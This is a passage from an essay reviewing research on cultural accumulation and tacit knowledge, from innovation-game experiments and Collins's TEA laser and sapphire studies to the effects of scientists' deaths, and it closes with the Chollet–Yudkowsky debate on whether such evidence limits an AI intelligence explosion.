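People who can all see each other's work may have fewer ideas between them. Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, had 144 students play a game about curing a virus. Players started with six ingredients and mixed them three at a time, over 72 attempts of 25 seconds each. Every mixture earned a score, and the best ones unlocked a new ingredient that made better mixtures possible. Two of the 56 possible starting mixtures opened paths to new ingredients, one to A1, A2 and A3, and the other to B1, B2 and B3. Further progress required combining A3 with B3.

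The students played in 24 groups of six. In half the groups, everyone saw everyone else's mixtures and scores after each attempt. In the other half, Derex and Boyd split the six players into three pairs, and for 36 attempts players saw only their partner's work. After that, individual players briefly visited other pairs.

Half of the twelve fully connected groups found A3 and a third found B3, but none found both. Seven of the twelve partly connected groups found both, and all seven then combined them.

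The fully connected groups failed because their members were quick to copy success. Players took up a useful new ingredient within two attempts almost 70% of the time. Once somebody found A1, the whole group soon worked on the A series, and anyone who went back to explore the B series would have lost points. These groups reached their best mixture after 35 attempts on average, less than halfway through the game. The separated pairs made slower progress at first, but they could end up on different series and later combine their results. In three of the five partly connected groups that failed, all three pairs had followed the same series. Chance alone would produce about that many failures, because if each pair is equally likely to take either series, all three will take the same one a quarter of the time, or in three groups out of twelve.

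Derex and Boyd built the need to combine A3 and B3 into their virus game, so the experiment can't show how often real progress depends on combining separate lines of work. In an earlier experiment by Winter Mason and Duncan Watts, participants searched a map for the most valuable spot, and better-connected groups did better, the opposite of Derex and Boyd's result. Derex and Boyd attribute the difference to the fact that a player could jump from any point on the map to any other, so one lucky guess could rescue a group that had settled on a poor spot. In the virus game, nobody could reach B3 without first going through B1 and B2.

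Copying was also effortless in the virus game, so the isolated pairs never lost anything they had learned. Outside the laboratory, small isolated groups risk losing skills, so Derex and Boyd expect an intermediate amount of contact to work best. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* extends the point to accurate copying and diversity, each of which can help or harm innovation. A research field in which every laboratory adopts the leading method within weeks risks the same early convergence, as does a group of AI agents that all think alike.

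### Improvement without understanding

People may improve a tool because they understand why it works, or by changing it more or less blindly and keeping whatever helps. Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) tried to tell these apart in *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology*, using a wheel that rolled down a one-metre sloping track. The wheel had four spokes, each with a movable weight, and participants tried to position the weights to make it reach the bottom as fast as possible. They worked in chains of five people. Each person had five attempts, then passed their last settings and the resulting speeds to the next.

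Two physical factors determine the wheel's speed, according to the French research agency CNRS. The wheel turns more easily when its weights are close to the axle, and it gets a better start when its centre of mass is high. These factors conflict because moving the top weight outward raises the centre of mass but makes the wheel harder to turn.

Participants also took a test in which they predicted which wheel in each of ten pairs would be faster. Five pairs differed in how far the weights were from the axle and five in the position of the centre of mass. Derex and colleagues had predicted that the wheels would get faster from one generation to the next while test scores would not improve, and both predictions were correct. Participants copied the faster settings they inherited, adjusted them a little and kept the changes that worked.

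In a second set of chains, participants could also write down a theory of how the wheel worked for the next person. This had no noticeable effect on the pace of improvement. Most people wrote a simple theory about one obvious feature, and Derex and colleagues found that inheriting such a theory narrowed what the next person tried. For example, someone who has learned only that weights belong near the axle will pull all four inward and never test moving the top one out.

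François Osiurak, a psychologist in Lyon, has led the opposition to this view. In *The elephant in the room*, Osiurak and Reynaud argue that researchers have focused on social abilities such as imitation and teaching and overlooked technical reasoning, the ability to work out how physical objects will act on one another. In *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture*, Osiurak, Lasserre and colleagues (2021) then repeated part of the wheel experiment. The wheels again got faster over the generations, but this time participants' understanding also improved.

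In a later paper from the same group, *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations*, Osiurak, Claidière and colleagues propose a different role for understanding. They suggest that learners rebuild a design from their own grasp of how it works rather than copying it blindly, and that because learners reason in similar ways, their changes tend to lead toward the same good designs. Reasoning would then help to preserve a technique as well as improve it, since a learner who understands a tool can repair a bad copy.

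The two teams disagree about whether understanding grew, and a ten-question test is a coarse measure of it. Even if understanding did grow, better wheels may have been the cause, since someone who inherits two fast wheels has better examples to learn from than someone who inherits two slow ones. The original experiment still seems convincing on the narrower claim that a technology can improve faster than its makers' understanding of it. In an encyclopedia entry, *Cumulative Culture* (2026), Derex himself now takes a moderate position, calling it an open question whether cumulative culture depends on causal reasoning or merely benefits from it.

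The wheel task also left out most of what makes know-how hard to pass on. Four numbers describe a setting completely, so a successor could reproduce the last wheel exactly using only codified knowledge. The experiment therefore tests whether people can improve something they don't understand when copying is nearly perfect, and it involves very little tacit skill.

### Knowledge that guides the search

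People rarely change a tool at random, even when they can't explain how it works. In *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, Derex and Boyd (2015) compared people with bots that could only combine items at random. They found that human reasoning contributed a good deal to innovation, and that groups produced more complex items than any isolated person could in the same time.

Yaman, Tian and Lindström (2025), in *Semantic knowledge guides innovation and drives cultural evolution*, used a version of the same game to study what the human advantage consists of. Players begin with six items, such as a stone and a branch, and combine up to three at a time to make new ones, such as a stone axe. Most combinations produce nothing, and even ten items allow 285 of them. Semantic knowledge, meaning knowledge of what things are like and what people use them for, lets players judge which combinations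 are worth trying.

Yaman and colleagues first simulated 100 individuals, each making ten attempts per generation. Some could copy recipes from the most successful individual. Some had a small neural network that learned which items are used similarly in recipes, so that if red paint works on a log, blue paint is worth trying too. Successful individuals had more offspring, who inherited the parent's network but started with only the six basic items.

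Knowledge alone and copying alone increased the number of items a population discovered by about the same amount. Together they produced roughly twice as many items as copying alone. Copied recipes gave the network more examples to learn from, and a better network found new recipes for others to copy.

The behavioural experiment had 1,243 participants and lasted about ten minutes. 421 played alone and 822 played in groups of six, whose members could look up each other's recipes. Half saw pictures of real objects and the other half saw abstract symbols, but the recipes were the same. The same players continued throughout, with no successive generations.

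Groups that saw real objects found about 70% more different items than groups that saw symbols, according to the study's regression estimates. Among people who saw real objects, those playing alone had about 40% more successes than random bots, and those in groups had about 40% more than those playing alone. People who saw symbols did no better than the bots when playing alone. They also gained less from being in a group than the bots did, apparently because they kept returning to recently used items or choosing pictures that looked different from each other.

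As in the simulation, copying and knowledge strengthened each other's effect on the number of different items a group found. The groups that copied most benefited most from seeing real objects. There was no such interaction in the number of successes each individual had, since a person can copy a recipe without knowing why it works.

The experiment by Yaman and colleagues can't support their strong claim that efficient innovation comes mainly from accumulated knowledge and not from general intelligence or reasoning. The game's designers chose recipes that make sense to people, so replacing the pictures with symbols also removed everything a clever player could have reasoned about. Even a very intelligent player would do no better than a bot at guessing which symbols go together. To compare intelligence with knowledge, the researchers would have needed to vary both.

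People learn mostly from others what stones and branches are good for, so part of what looks like individual insight in these games is knowledge that earlier generations accumulated. The same may be true of research taste. Yaman and colleagues warn that accumulated knowledge may also steer people away from discoveries that run against common sense.

### Strategies first found by machines

*Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people would keep this kind of strategy once a machine had found it. Participants made ten moves through a network of linked points, gaining or losing points with each move. Moves worth 200 were easy to find. Participants could reach moves worth 400 only after at least three losses of 50, so the best strategy was to accept early losses. A player who avoided losses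 could earn at most 2,000 points, while one who accepted them could earn up to 2,650.

The 1,155 participants formed 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the populations, machines took three of the eight places in the first generation, and all later players were human. Players in later generations saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to watch. They knew that some of those five might be machines, but not which ones. Nobody played the same network twice, so learners had to pick up the general strategy rather than copy a list of moves.

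In the all-human populations, one person out of 600 discovered the strategy, and four others learned it from them. In all 15 populations that had included machines, people learned the strategy in the next generation. At least one person was still using it in every generation to the end in nine of these populations, but it died out in the other six. People's average advantage over the all-human populations also shrank, from about 405 points per network just after the machines left to about 229 three generations later.

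People saw only the machines' moves, with no explanation, yet between 30% and 50% of players in each later generation described the strategy in their own words when the researchers asked. Some had therefore turned a demonstration into codified knowledge, although the researchers didn't pass these written descriptions on.

The machines had an advantage because they could practise much faster than people, not because they reasoned better in any ordinary sense. They learned by trial and error, and could practise on a thousand networks in the five minutes that people spent practising on six. Like the human players, they could see only the next set of moves, and they did no planning.

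Brinkmann and colleagues had to adjust the difficulty carefully to get this result. In pilot studies, people found simpler strategies without help and couldn't learn strategies that needed long, exact sequences of moves. In a simulation, machine discoveries lasted only if learners copied the best performers instead of choosing whom to copy at random. Machine discoveries that people can't learn may still be useful, but people would keep depending on the machines.

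### From ten-minute games to years of research

Short games are good for showing that a mechanism can work. Because researchers control who learns from whom, they can be fairly sure that contact narrowed the search in the virus game, or that machines were the source of the better strategy. The games don't show how large these effects are in a research field, because the participants were mostly students or paid online volunteers with no specialist training, and nobody needed years of practice to use what they copied.

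The biggest difference between these games and AI research is probably how slow and expensive it is to test an idea. All of the games gave players an accurate score within seconds or minutes. At the virus game's pace of 25 seconds per attempt, a player could test all 285 combinations of ten items in about two hours. If each attempt took a week, like the large training run in the earlier data filter example, testing them all would take five and a half years. Trial and error without understanding is a reasonable way to improve a wheel that rolls down a track in a few seconds. Knowing which trials to skip is far more valuable when each one is slow and expensive, so the wheel experiment probably understates the value of understanding in AI research. Scores in research are also less reliable. The data filter looked best in small runs and then failed in a large one, and copying whoever seems most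 successful works badly when nobody can yet tell who that is.

The results suggest that progress depends on individual reasoning multiplied by accumulation, rather than on either one alone. In Yaman and colleagues' simulation, knowledge and copying were each useful separately, and each made the other more valuable. Reasoning and accumulation probably interact in the same way, because a good reasoner gets further with more inherited solutions to work on, and a group accumulates solutions faster when its members make sensible guesses.

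These experiments varied the number of models, the contact between players, the knowledge players could use and the number of practice attempts, but none compared groups of ordinary people with groups of much more intelligent ones. They therefore give no estimate of how much accumulated knowledge a far better reasoner could do without.

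## Case studies of tacit knowledge and studies of lost experts

Working scientists, unlike the players in the group experiments, use skills that took years to acquire, and a colleague in another city may have only a published paper to learn them from. Sociologists have followed groups of scientists who tried to learn such skills from papers. Economists have measured what happens to research when experienced people die or lose their posts.

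### Building a laser from published papers

In the late 1960s, many laboratories were trying to make gas lasers more powerful by raising the gas pressure. These lasers need an electric discharge that spreads evenly through the gas, but at higher pressures the discharge tends to collapse into an arc. In 1968, a Canadian defence laboratory prevented this by firing very short pulses across the gas instead of along it, so that an arc had no time to form. The laboratory announced the device in early 1970, after two years of secrecy, and it became known as the TEA laser, for "transversely excited atmospheric pressure".

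*The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) traced how the technique for building a TEA laser reached seven British laboratories that had built one, or were trying to, by the summer of 1971. Collins interviewed scientists at all seven, and later at the North American laboratories that had helped them. The laser was small and fairly cheap, with equipment costing between £500 and £2,000. Anyone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days.

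Several of the scientists Collins spoke to had tried to build a working laser from written sources alone, sometimes including drafts and internal reports, but none had succeeded. Those who did build one had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with one. One visit was often not enough, and people went back with more questions after their own version failed. Scientists twice tried to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser, and failed both times.

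The missing details often seemed too trivial to mention. Collins gives an example in the Physics Today interview *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*. The pulse came from a large capacitor, which stores electric charge and releases it suddenly. A circuit diagram shows which parts connect but not how far apart they are, so someone working from it would naturally put this heavy object on the bench, with a long lead running up to the top electrode. The long lead had too much inductance, meaning it resisted sudden changes in current, and the laser didn't work. Visitors to a successful laboratory would have seen a metal frame holding the capacitor close to the electrode.

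Written information could also mislead people by being too exact. One laboratory passed on equations for the curved shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that even tiny machining errors would matter. A second laboratory could not machine them that precisely, and lost perhaps six months and £2,000. A third had built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American group had built one with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

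The people with working lasers couldn't have prevented all these failures, because they didn't fully understand the device either. One developer told Collins about having four mutually contradictory theories of how it worked.

But secrecy explains some of the failures. A member of the Canadian laboratory admitted that a published article contains enough to prove its authors succeeded, but never enough to let anyone else repeat the work. Most of the British universities saw each other as competitors. They let visitors look around and answered their questions, but volunteered little. One scientist claimed to have always told "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth".

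Nobody seems to have written a complete and honest manual during the period Collins studied, so the study does not show how much one would have helped a newcomer. It also covers only a few laboratories. Collins acknowledges that the case suited the argument unusually well, because the technique was new and much of the skill was visible in the apparatus.

### Twenty years to repeat a measurement

Secrecy played a smaller part in the case Collins (2001) describes in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*. The quality factor, or Q, of a material indicates how long it rings after being struck. Physicists planning gravitational-wave detectors wanted mirrors with a very high Q, because these would add less noise to the signal. For about 20 years, Vladimir Braginsky's group at Moscow State University had been reporting values of up to 400 million for sapphire at room temperature. Laboratories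 in the United States, Australia and Scotland tried to repeat the measurement, but none got above about 50 million until 1999.

The experimenters hang a small sapphire cylinder in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, set it ringing, and use a laser to watch the vibration die away. Energy can leak into the thread, the clamp that holds it or the remaining air, and any leak makes the Q look lower than it is. The measured Q is much less likely to be too high by accident. Western physicists therefore had some reason to believe the Russians, but several suspected that the Russian crystals were special, and others did not trust the result at all.

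In the summer of 1998 a group from Glasgow University spent a week in Moscow, and then a Russian physicist, whom Collins calls Checkhov, spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q. Checkhov left behind a piece of sapphire, and the Glasgow group spent three weeks trying 20 ways of hanging it but got a Q no higher than about 20 million. They wrote to Checkhov and were told that the piece was not as good as he had said. The Glasgow physicists were still convinced that the Russian results were real because they had watched Checkhov work, though in another field this might have ended the collaboration.

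Checkhov returned in the summer of 1999 with another piece of sapphire. After about 90 hours in the laboratory over one week, the group measured a Q of more than 100 million, the first such measurement in the West. They got a similar result with American sapphire. One of the Glasgow physicists then repeated the measurement at Stanford, with no Russian present.

Much of what the Glasgow group learned was about how to spend their time. They had been pumping air out of the chamber for two and a half hours before each run, while Checkhov pumped for half as long and saved the best vacuum for the final measurements. Checkhov also used a very short thread, which made it less likely that the thread would vibrate in time with the crystal and drain its energy. Most importantly, when several runs in a row gave the same disappointing value, the Glasgow physicists had accepted it as the true one, whereas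 Checkhov would go on making tiny adjustments for days.

Checkhov also gave the Glasgow group fine Chinese silk thread to replace the steel piano wire they had been using to hang the crystal. The thread needed a little grease, because a dry thread could stick and slip against the crystal, but too much let the crystal wobble. Checkhov sometimes greased the thread by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind an ear. The Glasgow physicists found that some people's skin worked better than others', and recorded in their notebook which colleague had greased which thread.

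The Russians had already published some of this in a book, which recommended a film of fat, such as pork fat, where the thread touched the crystal. The book also had a drawing of a crystal on a very short thread, but a reader could easily have taken it for a simplified diagram. The Western groups had instructions for at least part of the technique but could not tell which details mattered.

The visits changed several things at once, which makes their effects hard to separate. They passed on skill, but they also gave the Glasgow group confidence that a high value was there to find, which Collins thinks made them willing to keep trying. Checkhov also brought new crystals and thread. Elsewhere, an Australian group briefly reported in July 1999 that it had independently repeated the Russian result using a tungsten wire, and an American group measured high values in glass by a different method.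 Tacit knowledge therefore seems to have shortened the search here without being the only way to succeed.

### Skills that lapse when work stops

A technique that people can learn only from its practitioners may die out when those practitioners stop working. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, make this argument about nuclear weapons. They conclude from the historical record and designers' recollections that designing the weapons depends both on published physics and on judgement that people pass on to one another. If design work ended and nobody trained a new generation, the weapons would be uninvented in an important but qualified sense, and developing them again would be partly like inventing them for the first time.

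The qualification matters because a later generation would still know that such weapons are possible. In the sapphire case, knowing that success was possible was enough to persuade people to continue after long periods of failure. The argument also relies partly on what designers remember about their own work, and experts may overestimate how hard they would be to replace. No country with an established programme has let a whole generation of designers go and then started again, so the claim is still a prediction.

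Aircraft factories offer more data. The cost of building a plane normally falls as a company builds more of them, because workers and managers learn from experience. Organizational forgetting is the opposite process, in which the company's experience wears off. Benkard (2000), in *Learning and Forgetting*, estimated its effect at Lockheed and found it important. In the usual way of modelling forgetting, a company keeps only a fraction of its experience from one month to the next and adds the planes it has just built:

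experience next month = share retained × experience now + planes built this month

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a factory retains 97% of its experience each month. If it builds four planes a month for many years, its experience levels off at the equivalent of 133 planes. If orders then fall to one plane a month for two years, its experience drops to about 81. Without forgetting, the 24 planes built in those two years would have lowered the cost per plane, but instead it rises.

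Rising costs can have causes other than forgetting. Clement (2011), in *Is forgetting a problem?*, describes a challenge from the economists Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski. Nickelsburg and Pilarski had analysed costs at the plane maker McDonnell Douglas. The three economists first looked at strikes, when supervisors took over on the production line. Costs at both McDonnell Douglas and Lockheed rose slightly just before and after the strikes, then soon returned to normal. Kleiner and colleagues interpret this as individual workers getting rusty while the organization forgot nothing.

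They then built a model of production costs that included strikes, parts shortages, and airlines' requests to take parts from unfinished planes to repair planes already in service. For McDonnell Douglas's MD-80, the model followed actual costs closely, even when costs rose as the factory increased production to meet new orders. For Lockheed's L-1011, the estimated role of forgetting shrank but did not vanish.

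Kleiner and colleagues make a good case that Benkard's approach exaggerated forgetting, but the evidence from strikes is limited. A strike is short, and the managers kept building planes throughout it. A years-long slump in which experienced people leave for good would be a harder test. For Lockheed, the economists also lacked direct data on parts shortages and had to use a substitute measure. Still, their objection is relevant well beyond aircraft, because a supply shortage can look just like a loss of know-how when only costs and output are observed.

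### The burden of knowledge

Losing an expert might do lasting harm partly because no single colleague knows everything the expert knew. The economist Benjamin Jones argued in 2009 that this problem gets worse as knowledge grows, and called it the burden of knowledge. Each generation of researchers inherits more knowledge than the one before, so a newcomer must either study longer to reach the frontier of a field or learn a narrower part of it. Researchers who specialize then need collaborators who know the other parts.

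Accumulated knowledge therefore helps researchers but also takes time to learn. In the previous section's games, players got further when they inherited more solutions, but they could learn a recipe in seconds. A researcher who spends ten years learning what others have found has ten fewer years to add to it.

Jones's argument rests on long-term trends among inventors, such as larger teams and narrower specialization, which have several possible explanations. Cheaper travel and communication make teams easier to form, expensive equipment gives people a reason to share, and research funders may favour large groups. The burden of knowledge also includes a great deal of codified knowledge, since newcomers need years to absorb textbooks and papers even if these leave nothing out. It is a limit on how fast people learn, whether or not what they need to know can be written down.

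### When a star scientist dies

Excellent scientists choose each other as collaborators, so economists can't measure a collaborator's effect just by comparing scientists who have excellent collaborators with those who don't. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) avoided this problem in *Superstar Extinction* by studying what happened after 112 leading American life scientists died suddenly while still active in research, at an average age of 57. These stars had an average of 47 co-authors each on the faculties of American medical schools. The researchers matched the co-authors with similar scientists whose star collaborators had not died, and compared how much each group published before and after the death, giving more weight to papers in frequently cited journals.

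Azoulay and colleagues found that co-authors' output fell by 5% to 8% after a star scientist's death. The drop became clear only after three or four years, and output had not recovered by the end of the study. Grief would probably have reduced output most at the start. The researchers also assigned randomly chosen dates of death to the comparison scientists' collaborators and found no effect, which suggests that the method alone did not produce the decline.

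The study tested three explanations for the decline:

- **Missing skills.** If teams were struggling to replace the star's expertise, the people who worked with the star most often or most recently should have suffered most. They did slightly worse than others, but chance could explain the difference.
- **Missing influence.** If stars mattered because they could get their friends grants and contacts, losses should have been larger when the star had ties to the panels that award government grants, or was at the centre of a large network. They were not. Former trainees of the star did no worse than other co-authors either.
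- **Missing ideas.** If co-authors relied on the star for ideas, those working on the most similar topics should have lost most. Output fell by about 12% for the quarter of co-authors whose topics overlapped most with the star's. Co-authors also lost more when the star's work was heavily cited, but not when the star had especially large grants.

Azoulay and colleagues conclude that stars were above all an irreplaceable source of ideas. The evidence favours this view but doesn't prove it. When they divided co-authors into four groups by how similar their topics were to the star's, they could not rule out that the loss was the same in all four. They also could not check whether stars had helped their co-authors by influencing journal editors.

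The study is a weak test of how much hands-on skill matters. It covers established faculty, most of whom had presumably learned their techniques long before, and leaves out the graduate students and junior researchers who learn at the bench. Co-authors at the star's institution lost no more than those elsewhere, but this does not establish that working side by side mattered little, because the institution may have compensated for the death, for example by giving the surviving colleagues more support.

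The line between ideas and tacit knowledge is also unclear. A star who tells a colleague which of three experiments is worth running is contributing an idea but also using research taste, and publication counts can't show whether that taste comes from reasoning or experience. Co-authors could still read all of the star's published work, so the decline does show that this work couldn't fully replace the star.

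### Outsiders enter the field

When a star scientist dies, the field may not decline even if the star's collaborators do. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examined what the other scientists in the field did after a star's death. The title comes from a remark by the physicist Max Planck, who thought that new truths become accepted when their opponents die and a new generation grows up with them.

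This time the study covered the deaths of 452 stars. For each of a star's recent papers, the researchers used an algorithm to find articles on similar topics, and treated those articles as a small field of research. They compared more than 3,000 such fields with about 31,000 similar fields whose stars were still alive. In the fields that lost a star, the number of papers by the star's former collaborators fell by 20.7%, while the number by people who had never worked with the star rose by 8.6%. Within five years, the newcomers had fully offset the decline. Overall, output rose by about 5%, though this could be due to chance.

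The new papers were disproportionately important ones:

| How often other papers cited the new work | Change in papers by non-collaborators after the star's death |
|---|---|
| Least-cited quarter | −3% |
| Second quarter | +1% |
| Third quarter | +3% |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +26% |
| Most-cited 1% | +38% |

Chance could explain the changes in the first three rows. Most of the growth came from scientists who had published little or nothing in the field before. They worked on the field's central topics but drew on newer research and on research from outside the field, and they often did not cite the star.

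The stars apparently did not keep these people out by controlling grants or journals, since only three of the 452 had recently sat on a panel that judged government grant applications and three others had edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that outsiders were reluctant to challenge a dominant figure. Newcomers arrived mainly in fields that had lost an especially prominent scientist, and less often where the star's former collaborators still controlled funding or journals. These last patterns are only correlations, because the deaths were not randomly distributed across types of field. About half of the stars died after a long illness, which gave them time to choose successors, but the main results were similar for sudden deaths.

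Together, the two studies suggest that losing an expert has mixed effects on research. The collaborators lost something they could not replace, but the field did not shrink, and some of its best later work came from people who never had what the collaborators had lost. In Derex and Boyd's virus game, well-connected players also tended to crowd into one line of work and neglect others. A leading expert may affect a field similarly, supplying good ideas while discouraging different ones.

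Most of the outsiders, however, were trained scientists who brought know-how from neighbouring fields, so their success does not show that people can do good research without tacit knowledge. Biomedical research also has a very large supply of such scientists. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their findings to fields with a different structure, such as particle physics, where a few huge teams share expensive equipment.

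### Losing people and losing buildings

Nazi Germany lost both scientists and laboratories within about twelve years, which allows a rough comparison of know-how with physical resources. From 1933 the government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome academics, and Allied bombing destroyed many university buildings during the Second World War. In *Bombs, brains, and science*, Waldinger (2016) measured how both losses affected physics, chemistry and mathematics departments in Germany and Austria, using records of scientists and publications from 1926 to 1980.

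Some departments lost nobody to the dismissals, while others lost as many as 60% of their professors, according to an essay on Waldinger's work, also titled *Bombs, Brains, and Science*. The mathematician David Hilbert, who had made Göttingen a world centre of the subject, is said to have told a Nazi official that "there is no mathematics in Göttingen anymore". The bombs also damaged some departments much more than others. Waldinger could therefore compare departments whose losses differed for reasons largely unrelated to how their research was already developing.

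Losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, a measure of how much output typically varied. Losing 10% of its buildings reduced output by 0.05. The effect of the dismissals lasted, while the effect of the bombing faded. The research-data company Clarivate quotes Waldinger as saying that the dismissals "effectively killed departments", with consequences decades later.

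Part of the immediate drop occurred because scientists who had left no longer published for their old department. This does not explain why the drop persisted, since a university can fill its vacant posts within a few years. Unwritten skills may have disappeared with the people who held them. But good scientists also attract other good scientists, so a department that loses its best people may recruit worse ones for decades even if it loses no technique. Political interference in appointments could have had the same effect. Some of the departments that lost most had been among the best in the world, and might have declined anyway.

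A lost building is also easier to replace than a lost professor, because money and a few years are enough to rebuild it, and this alone might explain the lasting difference. Post-war reconstruction may even have given some departments better laboratories than before.

Even if know-how explains the result, that know-how survived outside Germany, because many of the dismissed scientists continued their research in Britain or the United States. German departments lost contact with them but still had their earlier papers in the library.

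Waldinger's comparison is weak evidence of how much experiments depend on equipment today. Mathematicians in the 1930s needed almost no equipment, and even experimental physicists used apparatus far cheaper than a modern particle accelerator. Where researchers must wait for scarce machines, losing 10% of the machines would probably reduce their output by much more than Waldinger's figure for buildings.

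### Could anyone have written it down?

Collins's own cases give critics of the idea of tacit knowledge good evidence. Some of the knowledge in them can be written as clear instructions, such as "Keep the lead between the capacitor and the electrode short", "use a short silk thread" and "pump for only an hour until the final runs". On this view, most tacit knowledge is merely undocumented, and better record-keeping would get rid of it. *A little knowledge* (2014), a Nature editorial on the sapphire affair, calls the significance of tacit knowledge "moot".

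The history of the TEA laser partly supports the critics. By 1974 a journal had published unusually full instructions for building one version, with scale drawings, photographs, manufacturers' part numbers and directions for making a special cutting tool. An American university laboratory set out to follow them. It first telephoned the authors to ask whether the machining had to be so precise, and after the call it decided to make the electrodes from graphite instead of aluminium. Collins's paper went to press before the outcome was known. The instructions had reduced the contact needed from several visits to at least one telephone call.

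Two Canadian companies began to manufacture the TEA laser, and a British laboratory that had failed to build its own bought one. Three of the seven British laboratories wanted a laser only as a source of radiation for other experiments, so a working machine would have been enough for them. Collins calls such equipment "turnkey" because its users need little of the skill that went into it. Only the manufacturers still needed that skill, and even they received continuing advice from the inventors along with the engineers' drawings.

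Collins also accepts that much knowledge is tacit only temporarily. In the sapphire paper, he says that none of the knowledge that passed between Moscow and Glasgow was the kind that people may never be able to explain. Some of it was information that nobody had thought to mention. Some became explicit only as the two groups worked together and noticed which habits made a difference. The right amount of grease was harder to explain because the physicists judged it by eye and had no words for it, but a future group might find a way to weigh the grease or a method that needs none.

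A simpler improvement would be to publish how difficult an experiment was. Collins suggests that papers should report how long the first success took, how many attempts failed, and how many runs the experimenters still need. From such a report, the Glasgow group could have learned not to give up after a morning of identical results. Scientists rarely include these details because they make them look less competent.

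The critics are therefore right that people could eventually have written down most of what was missing in these two cases, though not at the beginning. The inventors of the TEA laser could not have warned others about the length of a lead before they knew that it mattered, and a list of every detail that might matter would have been endless. They learned which details mattered partly by watching other people's copies fail, and documentation could not replace that process.

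The statistical studies involve other kinds of loss. A dead scientist's laboratory notebooks might have preserved some techniques, but not the ideas the scientist would have had later. Much of the German departments' loss may have been their ability to attract talented people, which no archive would have preserved.

Tacit knowledge thus seems to delay other researchers rather than stop them permanently. Full instructions for the TEA laser appeared within about four years of its announcement, while the sapphire measurement took around 20 years to reach the West. During these delays, the few groups with the skill had a large advantage over equally clever competitors. Collins points out that a developing science always has new experiments that nobody fully understands yet, so researchers at the frontier keep needing knowledge that no one has written down.

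## Whether the evidence from human groups applies to AI systems

Every person has to learn a craft from the beginning, and much of what an expert knows dies with them. An AI system's skills are stored in files that anyone with enough computers can copy exactly, thousands of times. AI systems could therefore keep what they learn without a large population to remember it, so cases where people lost the skill of building canoes or could not repeat an experiment may be a poor guide to them.

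### Civilization or the single brain

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, argued in the 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* that evidence from humans does apply to AI. Chollet thought that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in books, tools and other people. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have known a few thousand words and never seen writing, and could have achieved little by modern standards. Chollet expected a superhuman AI in today's world to be limited in the same way, and to do about as well as a clever person living now. As evidence, Chollet cited the fact that people with exceptionally high IQs don't solve problems or gain power in proportion to their scores. Chollet concluded that civilization as a whole will build superhuman AI, at roughly the pace of earlier progress, and that brains "were never a significant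 bottleneck" in designing AI.

Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017) that differences between people reveal little about what a very different mind could do. He argued that all human brains have the same basic design and similar sizes, so Einstein's can't have had a large advantage over anyone else's. The gap between people and chimpanzees is much wider, and it matters a great deal. Someone who had studied only the cleverest chimpanzees could have used Chollet's reasoning to conclude that nobody would ever walk on the moon.

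This is a good objection, and it also applies to the evidence from islands and laboratory games, which compares groups of people with similar abilities.

Yudkowsky's main example is AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program that plays the board game Go. People had built up knowledge of Go over centuries. AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules, played against itself, and surpassed all human players in three days. Yudkowsky saw no strong reason why a more general system couldn't surpass what people know about reasoning or doing science.

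*Limits to Learning*, a forum essay that draws on Henrich's work, replies that Go is a special case because a program can play itself as often as its computers allow and every game has a clear result, whereas most real tasks offer no such supply of data. AI research is somewhere in between, because an AI system can run many of its own experiments in software, but every result requires compute. *Limits to Learning* also asks whether a reader would prefer an IQ of 200 or early access to every research paper of the next fifty years. Most researchers would be wise to choose the papers. But someone has to write those papers first, and the comparison doesn't show how quickly a group of AI systems could do so.

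Another of Yudkowsky's examples is weaker. Garry Kasparov, then the world's best chess player, once won a game against thousands of people who coordinated their moves in an online forum, led by four chess masters. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that human minds combine badly because speech is too slow. But Kasparov, like his opponents, had learned from generations of earlier players. The game is therefore a reason to doubt that crowds use inherited knowledge well, but it doesn't test how much that knowledge matters.

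Yudkowsky accepted that experiments would slow progress. In one thought experiment, AI researchers think a thousand times faster but still run their tests on ordinary computers. Yudkowsky guessed that progress might then be 50 times faster. By Amdahl's law, that is possible only if waiting for experiments was no more than about 2% of research time before the speedup. In the earlier example of a research cycle that is half human work and half waiting, the same researchers would slightly less than double the pace. Yudkowsky assumed that they would switch to smaller and quicker experiments, so the guess depends on how well small experiments can replace large ones.

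### Whether AI could repeat the human jump

Henrich's account of human history can support opposite predictions about AI. One is that progress will jump. The human and chimpanzee lineages split only a few million years ago, which is recent in evolutionary terms, yet humans now dominate the planet. If a modest change in brains had such large effects, a modest improvement in AI might too.

*Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes an objection from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. He argues that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to make technology, do science or accumulate culture, because these abilities had little to do with the problems chimpanzees faced. A sudden gain in an ability is less surprising when there was no earlier pressure to improve it. AI companies, however, have been trying to build useful systems all along, so their gains should come gradually.

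The Cultural Brain Hypothesis weakens this objection. In Muthukrishna and colleagues' simulations, evolution did select for cultural ability once there was enough useful knowledge to copy, but only under special conditions, including very accurate copying and enough individual learning to produce that knowledge. AI systems might similarly improve slowly until they can build on each other's work, and then improve quickly.

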